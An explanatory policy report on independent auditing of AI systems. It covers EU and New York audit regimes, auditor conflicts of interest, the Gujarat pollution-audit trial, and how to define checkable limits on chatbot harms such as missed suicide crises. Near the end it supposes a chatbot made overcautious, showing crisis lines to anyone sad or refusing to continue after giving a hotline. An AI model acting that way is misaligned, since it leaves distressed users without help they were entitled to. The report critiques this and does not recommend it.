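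FTI's audit therefore found problems in areas that also concerned the Commission, which is some evidence that a hired auditor can find serious faults. But the Commission announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before X published the audit, so the published report did not alert the Commission to the problems. One platform is also too few to show how often auditors and the Commission agree.

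DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO for the second round instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. The act requires a company to respond to its auditor's findings, but it does not stop the company from hiring a different auditor the next year.

### ChatGPT comes under the act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot it had put in this category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to children and to users' mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Services must publish their audits from the second year these duties apply, so the public may not see an audit of ChatGPT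 before 2028.

The audit may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. The designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though they acknowledge that this is unsettled.

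Whether the audit covers chat as well as search matters for users in crisis. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they have given away their dog and want to say goodbye is unlikely to trigger a web search. If the audit covers only search, the auditor could give a positive opinion on mental well-being without examining any such conversation. If it also covers chat, the auditor will still need a criterion for how many crises the chatbot may miss, which the act does not supply.

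### Bad rules or bad audits?

Many of New York's problems were beyond the control of even an excellent auditor. An auditor cannot test a tool if its owner has decided that the law does not apply, or force an employer to publish a report. The city could fix these faults by changing the rules. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public archive of audits, which would stop employers from quietly replacing old reports.

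Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. With a minimum, a bad result would have a consequence beyond publicity. But employers would also have a stronger reason to choose data that puts them just above the minimum, so New York would need strict sampling rules too. The city currently lets auditors leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the omission.

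Auditors were responsible for other failures. An auditor who tests random numbers has not tested the tool, even if the rules allow it. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. One auditor gave "passes" to tools when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The rules made such audits easier to sell. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

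Even with better rules and better auditors, audits could not fully measure how tools treat every group, because applicants can decline to state their race and some groups are too small. If a tool advances 3 of 10 Native American applicants and the highest group's rate is 40 percent, the impact ratio is 0.75, but one more success would raise it to 1. New York therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sensible, but the applicants left out of the published results are mostly Indigenous, so Indigenous applicants learn the least from the law about how the tools treat them.

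The EU has had difficulty with systemic risks partly because limits on some of them are hard to write. Regulators could, for example, set a maximum time for a platform to act on reports of posts that encourage self-harm, and auditors could check whether the platform met it. A similar limit for damage to elections would be much harder to write, because there is no accepted way to measure how much of the damage a platform caused.

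## Does it matter who pays the auditor and who sees the report?

In New York and the EU, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in most fields. The best evidence that this distorts audits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories there no longer chose or paid their auditors, and engineers rechecked some of the results, false reports that a factory met its pollution limits fell by about 80 percent. The evidence on publicity is weaker. It suggests that companies fix faults after a public audit names them, but perhaps only the faults that the audit measured.

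### How the conflict works

Suppose the chatbot company wants an auditor to confirm that its product misses at most 10 crises in 1,000 test conversations. Three firms bid for the work. All are honest, but they judge borderline conversations differently and would count 8, 11 and 14 misses. If the company knows the firms' reputations, it can pass by hiring the most lenient one.

An auditor paid by the company it audits depends on that company for both its fee and its access, and pressing for awkward records may annoy the people who grant that access. The company also decides at the end of the year whether to renew the contract. X, for example, changed auditors after a critical first report, though the criticism may not have been the reason. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to settle close calls in the client's favour.

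A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still believe future work or access depends on a favourable finding. This applies even to evaluators who take no fee, such as METR, which left some unflattering claims out of its study of four AI companies to stay on good terms with them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from the company on a scale of 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same managers gets 1. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2, which is where they place most third-party audits of algorithms. For a 3, someone other than the company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. An unpaid evaluator whom the company can turn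 away would not get a 3.

Shared technology can tie an auditor to a company, as money can. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relied on AI agents to read the records. If an AI auditor comes from the same model family as the system it checks, both may miss the same faults, and adding more such auditors helps little. If the errors of any two auditors have a correlation of ρ, *n* auditors are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

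### Enron, Wirecard and Boeing

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, split almost evenly between the audit and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's accountants met and discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from a partnership linked to the company. They kept Enron as a client, estimating that fees could reach $100 million a year and judging that they could manage the risks, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). After Enron went bankrupt that December, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing asked whether it was a conflict of interest for an auditor to depend on an audited company for "tens of millions of dollars in consulting contracts."

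Ernst & Young approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. Wirecard had chosen and paid its auditor, but so had thousands of companies whose accounts were sound. The case shows that auditors paid by the companies they audit can fail badly, but not how often they do or how much the fee contributes. The Congressional Research Service (2002) treated as an open question whether consulting work had compromised the independence of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

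The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorised some of Boeing's own employees to certify aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX then killed 346 people within five months. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) describes a congressional finding that this arrangement had created "inherent conflicts of interest." In some cases, the authorised employees had not told the FAA about possible safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

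The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also says that in a 2016 survey of Boeing staff, nearly 40 percent of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees, but the first was dated June 2019, three months after the aircraft had been grounded.

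Having a public body in charge did not solve the problem either. According to the congressional report, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Government auditors would not depend on an AI company's fees, but managers who want the industry to succeed could still pressure them.

### The trial in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a different way of choosing and paying auditors. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to commission an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

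The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

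The researchers randomly divided 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
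- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the factories as just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the engineers found 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

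Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. These firms were more truthful when their incentives changed, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports a single 28 percent cut for air and water pollution combined, which hides this difference. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme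 readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit.

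Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. The reform also did not lead more factories to file a report. About three in ten in each group filed none, and audits were also missing in New York. The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300.

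In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now assigns the auditor, and factories again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. If this works as well as the trial did, a central fund may be unnecessary, as long as the company can neither choose the auditor nor bargain over the fee.

### A market with few auditors and few clients

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but frontier AI has only a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes, which together employ perhaps a few hundred full-time staff. There are not many more companies for them to examine. If only two organisations can judge a test for biological weapons, choosing one at random still prevents the company from picking the more lenient one, but it offers little variety. Learning how an AI company works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields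 should last longer than a year.

In theory, auditors in a small market behave better because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Credit rating provides a test of this theory because a few agencies dominate the business. In research that Duflo and colleagues cite, economists compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, so reputation evidently did not remove the conflict of interest.

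Rechecks would work well for some AI claims. A second auditor could rerun 200 of the 1,000 crisis conversations if the company had kept the same version of the chatbot. A conclusion that the risk of sabotage is "very low" is much harder to recheck, because two careful reviewers can read the same evidence and honestly disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, since nobody may ever learn which reviewer was right.

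Factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI company that volunteers for an audit can refuse an unwelcome auditor or withdraw. More honest reports may do little to reduce harm if nobody who reads them can penalise the company. But the finding that the same audit firms reported differently under different rules probably applies to AI audits too, because it concerns how auditors respond to incentives and has little to do with pollution.

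### When an audit names companies in public

In Gujarat, the regulator read the reports and punished the worst offenders. Auditors can instead publish the results and let customers, journalists and competitors put pressure on the companies. Gender Shades did this in early 2018. It tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the audit named them in public.

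In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap between each product's error rates for the groups on which it worked worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
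| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is some evidence that the audit influenced them.

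The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence. Nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them deliberately, Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem but still had a large gap, so awareness of the audit cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups. With only five companies, other differences between them could easily explain the results.

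The companies may also have fixed little beyond what the audit measured. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon and Microsoft on several face-analysis tasks and found the smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task on which both had already faced public audits. Similarly, after a critical report on how its chatbot handles suicide, a company could improve those responses and leave its handling of eating disorders unchanged.

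Even so, independent measurement was useful to readers. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence, which a reader of the headline figure would not have noticed.

Gender Shades could be published freely because it tested products that any customer could use. An auditor who needs internal records has to negotiate with the company over publication. Brundage and colleagues warn that media criticism of a frank report can lead companies to hide information, or assessors to soften their conclusions. This is a reason to protect trade secrets and give a company time to fix a dangerous flaw, but a poor reason to keep the main conclusion private, because then the company alone decides whether a bad result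 has consequences. At Boeing, for example, the concerns raised in 2016 were not passed beyond the people who had a schedule to meet.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | A common fund pays the auditor, ideally one that somebody else has chosen | Somebody has to run the fund, and companies will lobby them; the company still controls access |
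| Insurers as payers | The auditor works for a business that loses money if it underestimates the risk | An insurer has little reason to look for harms that its policies do not cover |
| Accreditation | Companies cannot pass off an unqualified firm as an auditor | Fewer auditors and higher fees; accredited auditors still depend on their clients |
| A body that inspects auditors | Someone repeats part of the auditor's work and can ban bad auditors | It needs the same scarce experts as the auditors |
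| Cooling-off periods | Staff have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits | Some of the best-qualified people cannot work for a time |
| Protected publication rights | A company cannot suppress an unfavourable conclusion | Companies may share less, and reports may reveal secrets |

The old system in Gujarat had accreditation, limits on how long an auditor could keep a client, and a threat to ban dishonest auditors. Auditors still reported false readings on a large scale. These safeguards may help if someone enforces them, but they are weak substitutes for changing who chooses the auditor and checking the auditor's work.

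After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The board decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors, but companies continued to choose and pay them. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, but they also say that financial auditing had turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. The accounting board had existed for several years by then, so inspection alone is probably not enough.

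Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural employers for auditors, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. This is plausible for ordinary losses such as a data breach. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, where the damage could far exceed any policy's limit, or for discrimination that victims never discover and so never sue over. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any one way of paying auditors, since so little evidence exists, but they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

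The evidence is strongest for paying auditors from a common pool, having an outside party assign them, and rechecking their work, though it comes from a very different industry. This arrangement would need a law, or an agreement that companies could not easily leave. In the meantime, the right to publish findings is easier to obtain, because a company can grant it by contract. That right would protect an auditor who wanted to be frank, though it would not stop one from being too lenient.

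Some of the people proposing remedies would profit from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises AI companies' September 2026 agreement with the White House, which calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified or what makes an assessor independent. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules could bring it customers and keep out competitors. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has authors at the AI Underwriting Company and at three organisations that could gain work from more auditing: METR, Transluce and Apollo Research.

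Their arguments may still be right, and Desai gives a good example: a firm that helped design a company's safety controls should not judge them. But the Gujarat trial gives some reason to doubt that accredited auditors find more faults, so readers should ask for evidence that they do. CDT warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a weak audit carried an official seal.

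### Can AI auditing do without insiders?

Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Many experts on frontier AI have worked for the companies, and many own shares in them, which former employees cannot easily sell because several of the companies are still private. Limits on income from a single client would also be hard to meet. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. An auditor with no other income would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for a deep audit.

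The objection is serious, because an independent auditor who does not understand the system will miss faults that an insider would see. But the people certifying Boeing's aircraft were well informed, and the problem was that they worked for Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an aviation engineer who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. His expertise was useful in both jobs, but he should not have held both at once.

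Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor would hold no shares in the company. A recent employee who disclosed any financial interest could join the team for a narrow technical task, but would not decide the overall conclusion. For the chatbot, a former engineer might explain how the crisis filter works and where its logs are, while someone without ties to the company chooses the test conversations and counts the misses. The former engineer could still steer the auditor away from a weakness, so a second expert should check the most important advice.

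## What must a limit on harm state before anyone can check it?

Even an independent auditor can't check a limit that people can read in different ways. Suppose the chatbot company promises to miss no more than 1 percent of crises. In one month, 10,000 users in crisis send 100,000 messages that show it, and the chatbot mishandles 500 of those messages, which come from 400 different people. The chatbot passes if the auditor counts messages, because the miss rate is 0.5 percent, but fails if the auditor counts people, because the rate is then 4 percent. Either count is correct, because the company never said whether the limit applies to messages or people.

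To settle disputes about a limit in advance, the company has to specify ten things: the harm, the unit counted, the population, the baseline for comparison, the numerical limit, the measuring method and its error, the period, the worst-affected group, what happens if the limit is breached, and who may change it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses many of these choices, drawing on limits in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping.

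### The ten parts

The limit should name a harm that an auditor can recognise in the records, such as a crisis conversation in which the chatbot never directs the user to help. Koessler and colleagues allow limits on potentially harmful events like this as well as on deaths and injuries. The likelihood of these events is usually easier to estimate than that of deaths and injuries, but an acceptable level is harder to choose because not every missed crisis ends in injury.

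The company also has to say how broad a category of harm the limit covers. A limit on the number of missed suicide risks alone should be lower than one that also includes self-harm and eating disorders, because it covers a smaller part of the total. US regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged.

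The unit for counting harm can be a message, a conversation or a person. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, found that chatbots often replied appropriately in brief exchanges about mental health but did much worse in long conversations. A company that tests only single replies could therefore report a low miss rate while failing the users who talk to its chatbot most.

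The population is the users and products that the limit covers. A limit for "teen accounts" would leave out teenagers who give a false age. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can estimate age from how people use it. But when testers registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, the accounts never switched to the teen version, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute.

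The baseline is the amount of harm that would occur anyway. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase as an absolute number, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. The right baseline is often unclear. If every company compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, each could justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

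A limit such as 1 percent means little until the company says how it will measure the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a company has to say whose ratings count. It also has to say whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of its margin of error.

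The period over which harm is measured also affects the result. A yearly average can stay within the limit despite a terrible week after a faulty update, while a daily figure will sometimes exceed it by chance. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm could fall outside the period.

A separate limit for the worst-affected group prevents good results for most users from hiding bad ones for a few. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for places where vulnerable people gather, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

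If a company has not said what it will do after breaching a limit, it can publish a result that exceeds the limit and carry on as before. Koessler and colleagues describe several possible responses, including adding safeguards before a release, notifying the board or a regulator, and running more tests with outsiders. A company can also set two limits, so that exceeding the lower one triggers an investigation and exceeding the higher one stops the release.

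A limit doesn't constrain a company that can raise it after a breach. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because the public bears much of the harm, but that companies should set them if regulators don't.

### Limits on capability, risk and observed impact

A company can set a limit on what its model can do, how likely the model is to cause harm, or how much harm has occurred. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold might be a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. A limit on observed impact might be a maximum number of crises that a chatbot missed in a month.

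Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly concern harm to society. A dangerous capability may cause little harm if malicious people cannot access the model or if society has good defences. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, such as expected deaths, which helps a company direct its safety work to where it prevents the most harm.

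But capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. Testers can examine what a model does, while an estimate of risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society is prepared. There are also few past incidents to learn from. The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is such a poor guide to risk that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to choose which models need closer scrutiny.

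Their solution is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that a model with a certain skill would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The company makes that skill its capability threshold. Testers then only have to check whether a model has the skill, and any model that does needs safeguards that at least halve the risk.

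These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If only 2 groups a year would try, the added risk would be 1 in 50,000, and the company could release the same model without extra safeguards. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose the lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Even a rough threshold is useful if the company sets it before seeing the estimate.

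For many everyday harms, a company can largely avoid this trade-off by counting what happened. Missed crises, for example, are close to the harm people care about and occur often enough to count. However, people may already have suffered by the time the company finds a breach, so a limit on observed impact cannot prevent a first catastrophe. Some everyday harms also lack a good measure. The four-fifths mark for hiring is crude, and there is no measure as widely accepted for disinformation. Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting such harms just because they are hard to measure.

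### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer and other outlets converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million | Share of messages |
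|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The two suicide percentages also measure different things. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. For messages, it also counted implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

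OpenAI counted people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Many of the 1.2 million would probably have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. If the number rose next year, ChatGPT might be making people worse, or it might be attracting more people who want to talk about their problems.

To learn about harm, readers would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI gave only a relative figure for this in real use. It estimated that recent changes had cut by 65 percent the share of responses on suicide and self-harm that fell short of its own standards, but it did not give the old rate. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response. If the old rate was 10 percent, the new one is 3.5 percent, and 42,000 people a week would get a poor response. If the old rate was 1 percent, the number would be 4,200.

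OpenAI did publish an absolute score on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new model met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates did not represent average use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9 percent of the time. A published failure rate for real conversations would have given journalists a better number to use.

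Even the count of people in distress is uncertain. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, a system that detects a useful share of cases will also flag people who do not have it. Suppose 0.15 percent of 800 million users are at risk, and the system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1.9 million people, roughly 800,000 of them by mistake. OpenAI did not publish its system's actual error rates.

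The figures are useful because they show the scale of the problem, but they are not a standard for acceptable impact. OpenAI named the signs it counted, the unit and the period. It did not set a maximum, compare the figures with a baseline, commit to act if they rose, or report that an outside body had checked them.

Georgetown Law (2025) made several of these points in a critique co-written by Sam Levine, now the commissioner responsible for enforcing New York's hiring law. The critique said OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, and had not committed to updating the figures regularly. It also said it was unclear how independent OpenAI's clinicians were, and it objected to OpenAI's warning that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. OpenAI has a fair reason for the warning, since its methods are still improving.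 But a company could meet almost any limit if it were free to change the measurement, so a company that changes its method should report results under both the old and new methods for a time.

### What OpenAI and others have published since

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress. In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised to include tests for under-18s in its system cards. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October.

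OpenAI does have a numerical target for one safeguard. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI aims to alert the parent within an hour of detecting a high-risk situation. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on more than a dozen new accounts, using conversations with explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

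Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Two arrived within an hour, one took three hours and one took three days. A one-hour target covers only the speed of alerts, so a company could meet it while failing to send most of the alerts it should. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the failure rate among the things OpenAI had not disclosed.

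The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside body, has come closer to a checkable limit than OpenAI has. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95 percent for detecting clear crisis disclosures. For the ChatGPT assessment, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. After the launch of the teen version, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. A 95 percent pass mark on 201 prompts would allow 10 misses, while missing one in four would mean about 50, a gap that chance alone is very unlikely to explain. ChatGPT also fell below 95 percent on three of the five severe harms tested.

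The institute fixed its criterion before the test, as an auditor should. But its prompts came from testers, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT misses crises in real use. It also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Its industry funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, but it still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for under-18s. The main weakness of its limit is that it does not bind OpenAI. The institute called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product to teenagers, but OpenAI had never promised to do anything if ChatGPT fell below 95 percent.

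### A sample standard for missed crises

The standard below is an illustration for the hypothetical companionship chatbot, and its numbers are invented. The hard cases that follow show where it needs changes. Suppose the chatbot has a million users a month, 50,000 of them in crisis.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | A missed crisis: a user shows signs of suicide risk, and the chatbot does not direct them to suitable help within two replies |
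| Unit | One person in one month, counted as missed if the chatbot misses any of their crises |
| Population | All users of the app, on every version, whatever age they gave |
| Baseline | None: a missed crisis counts even if the user would have received no help elsewhere |
| Number | No more than 1 percent of people in crisis |
| Method and error | An outside examiner samples real conversations, including some that no filter flagged; two clinicians judge each one and a third settles disagreements; the top of the 95 percent confidence range must be below the limit |
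| Period | Each calendar month, with results published within 30 days |
| Worst-affected group | No more than 2 percent of people in crisis in any age group or major language |
| Action on breach | The company tells its board and the public within a day; within a week, it restores the last version that met the limit for the affected users, or suspends long personal conversations |
| Changes | The company may tighten the limit at any time; to loosen it, the company needs the consent of an outside panel of clinicians and people who have lived through a crisis, and no change applies to past months |

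Measurement would be the most expensive part. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so an examiner of a similar service would have to check about 200,000 randomly chosen users to find 300 such people. It would be cheaper to read many of the conversations that the company's filters flag and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the results. Reading only flagged conversations would repeat the main weakness of the study of 20,000 conversations with Ash.

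The examiner would also need access to private conversations, so the company would have to get users' consent or remove identifying details. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere have recommended some of what such an examination would require. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* calls for independent evaluators to assess chatbots used for mental health and for developers to give outside auditors access to their models.

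### More users at the same rate

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning or intent stayed at 0.15 percent, the number of people showing them would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.5 million in less than a year.

The sample standard has the same problem. If 50,000 users are in crisis each month and the chatbot misses 0.8 percent of them, it misses 400 people. If its user base doubles, the risk to each user stays the same and the chatbot still meets the standard, but it misses 800 people a month. The Youth AI Safety Institute considers scale for this reason, noting that a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can affect an enormous number of children in a popular one.

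A fixed maximum of 500 people a month would catch the increase, but it could also do harm by forcing the company to turn new users away. If those users came from a competitor that misses 5 percent of crises, fewer of them would get help in a crisis. A better rule would require a review when the estimated number passes 500. The company would have to publish what it could do to reduce the number, what that would cost and, if it declined to act, why. A larger company can usually afford more safeguards, so the outside panel could also lower the 1 percent limit as the service grows.

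### A better average and a worse-off minority

Suppose that 45,000 of the people in crisis are adults and 5,000 are teenagers, and that the chatbot misses 0.9 percent of each group, or 450 people. After an update, it misses only 0.4 percent of the adults but 3 percent of the teenagers. The overall rate falls to 0.66 percent, or 330 people, but the number of teenagers missed rises from 45 to 150.

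This breaks the 2 percent limit for each group. Restoring the old version for everyone would be a poor response, because the total would go back up to 450. The sample standard requires restoring it only for the affected users. If teenagers return to the old version and adults keep the new one, the chatbot misses 225 people, fewer than under either version alone. But the company would have to know which users are teenagers, which is difficult when many give a false age.

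Small groups are harder to protect. If only 40 speakers of some language are in crisis in a month, a single miss produces a miss rate of 2.5 percent. If the chatbot's true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of at least one miss that month would still be about one in three. The examiner could combine a year of results for such groups, but it might then take months to detect a real problem. In the meantime, clinicians who speak the language could run test conversations.

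### A chatbot that is too cautious

The company could meet the 1 percent limit by having the chatbot show a crisis line to everyone who mentions feeling sad, or by having it give a hotline number and then refuse to continue. Either would reduce misses, but users might find the chatbot useless or learn to hide their distress from it. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop, reports that some users prefer talking to AI and do not want the chatbot to refer them to a person.

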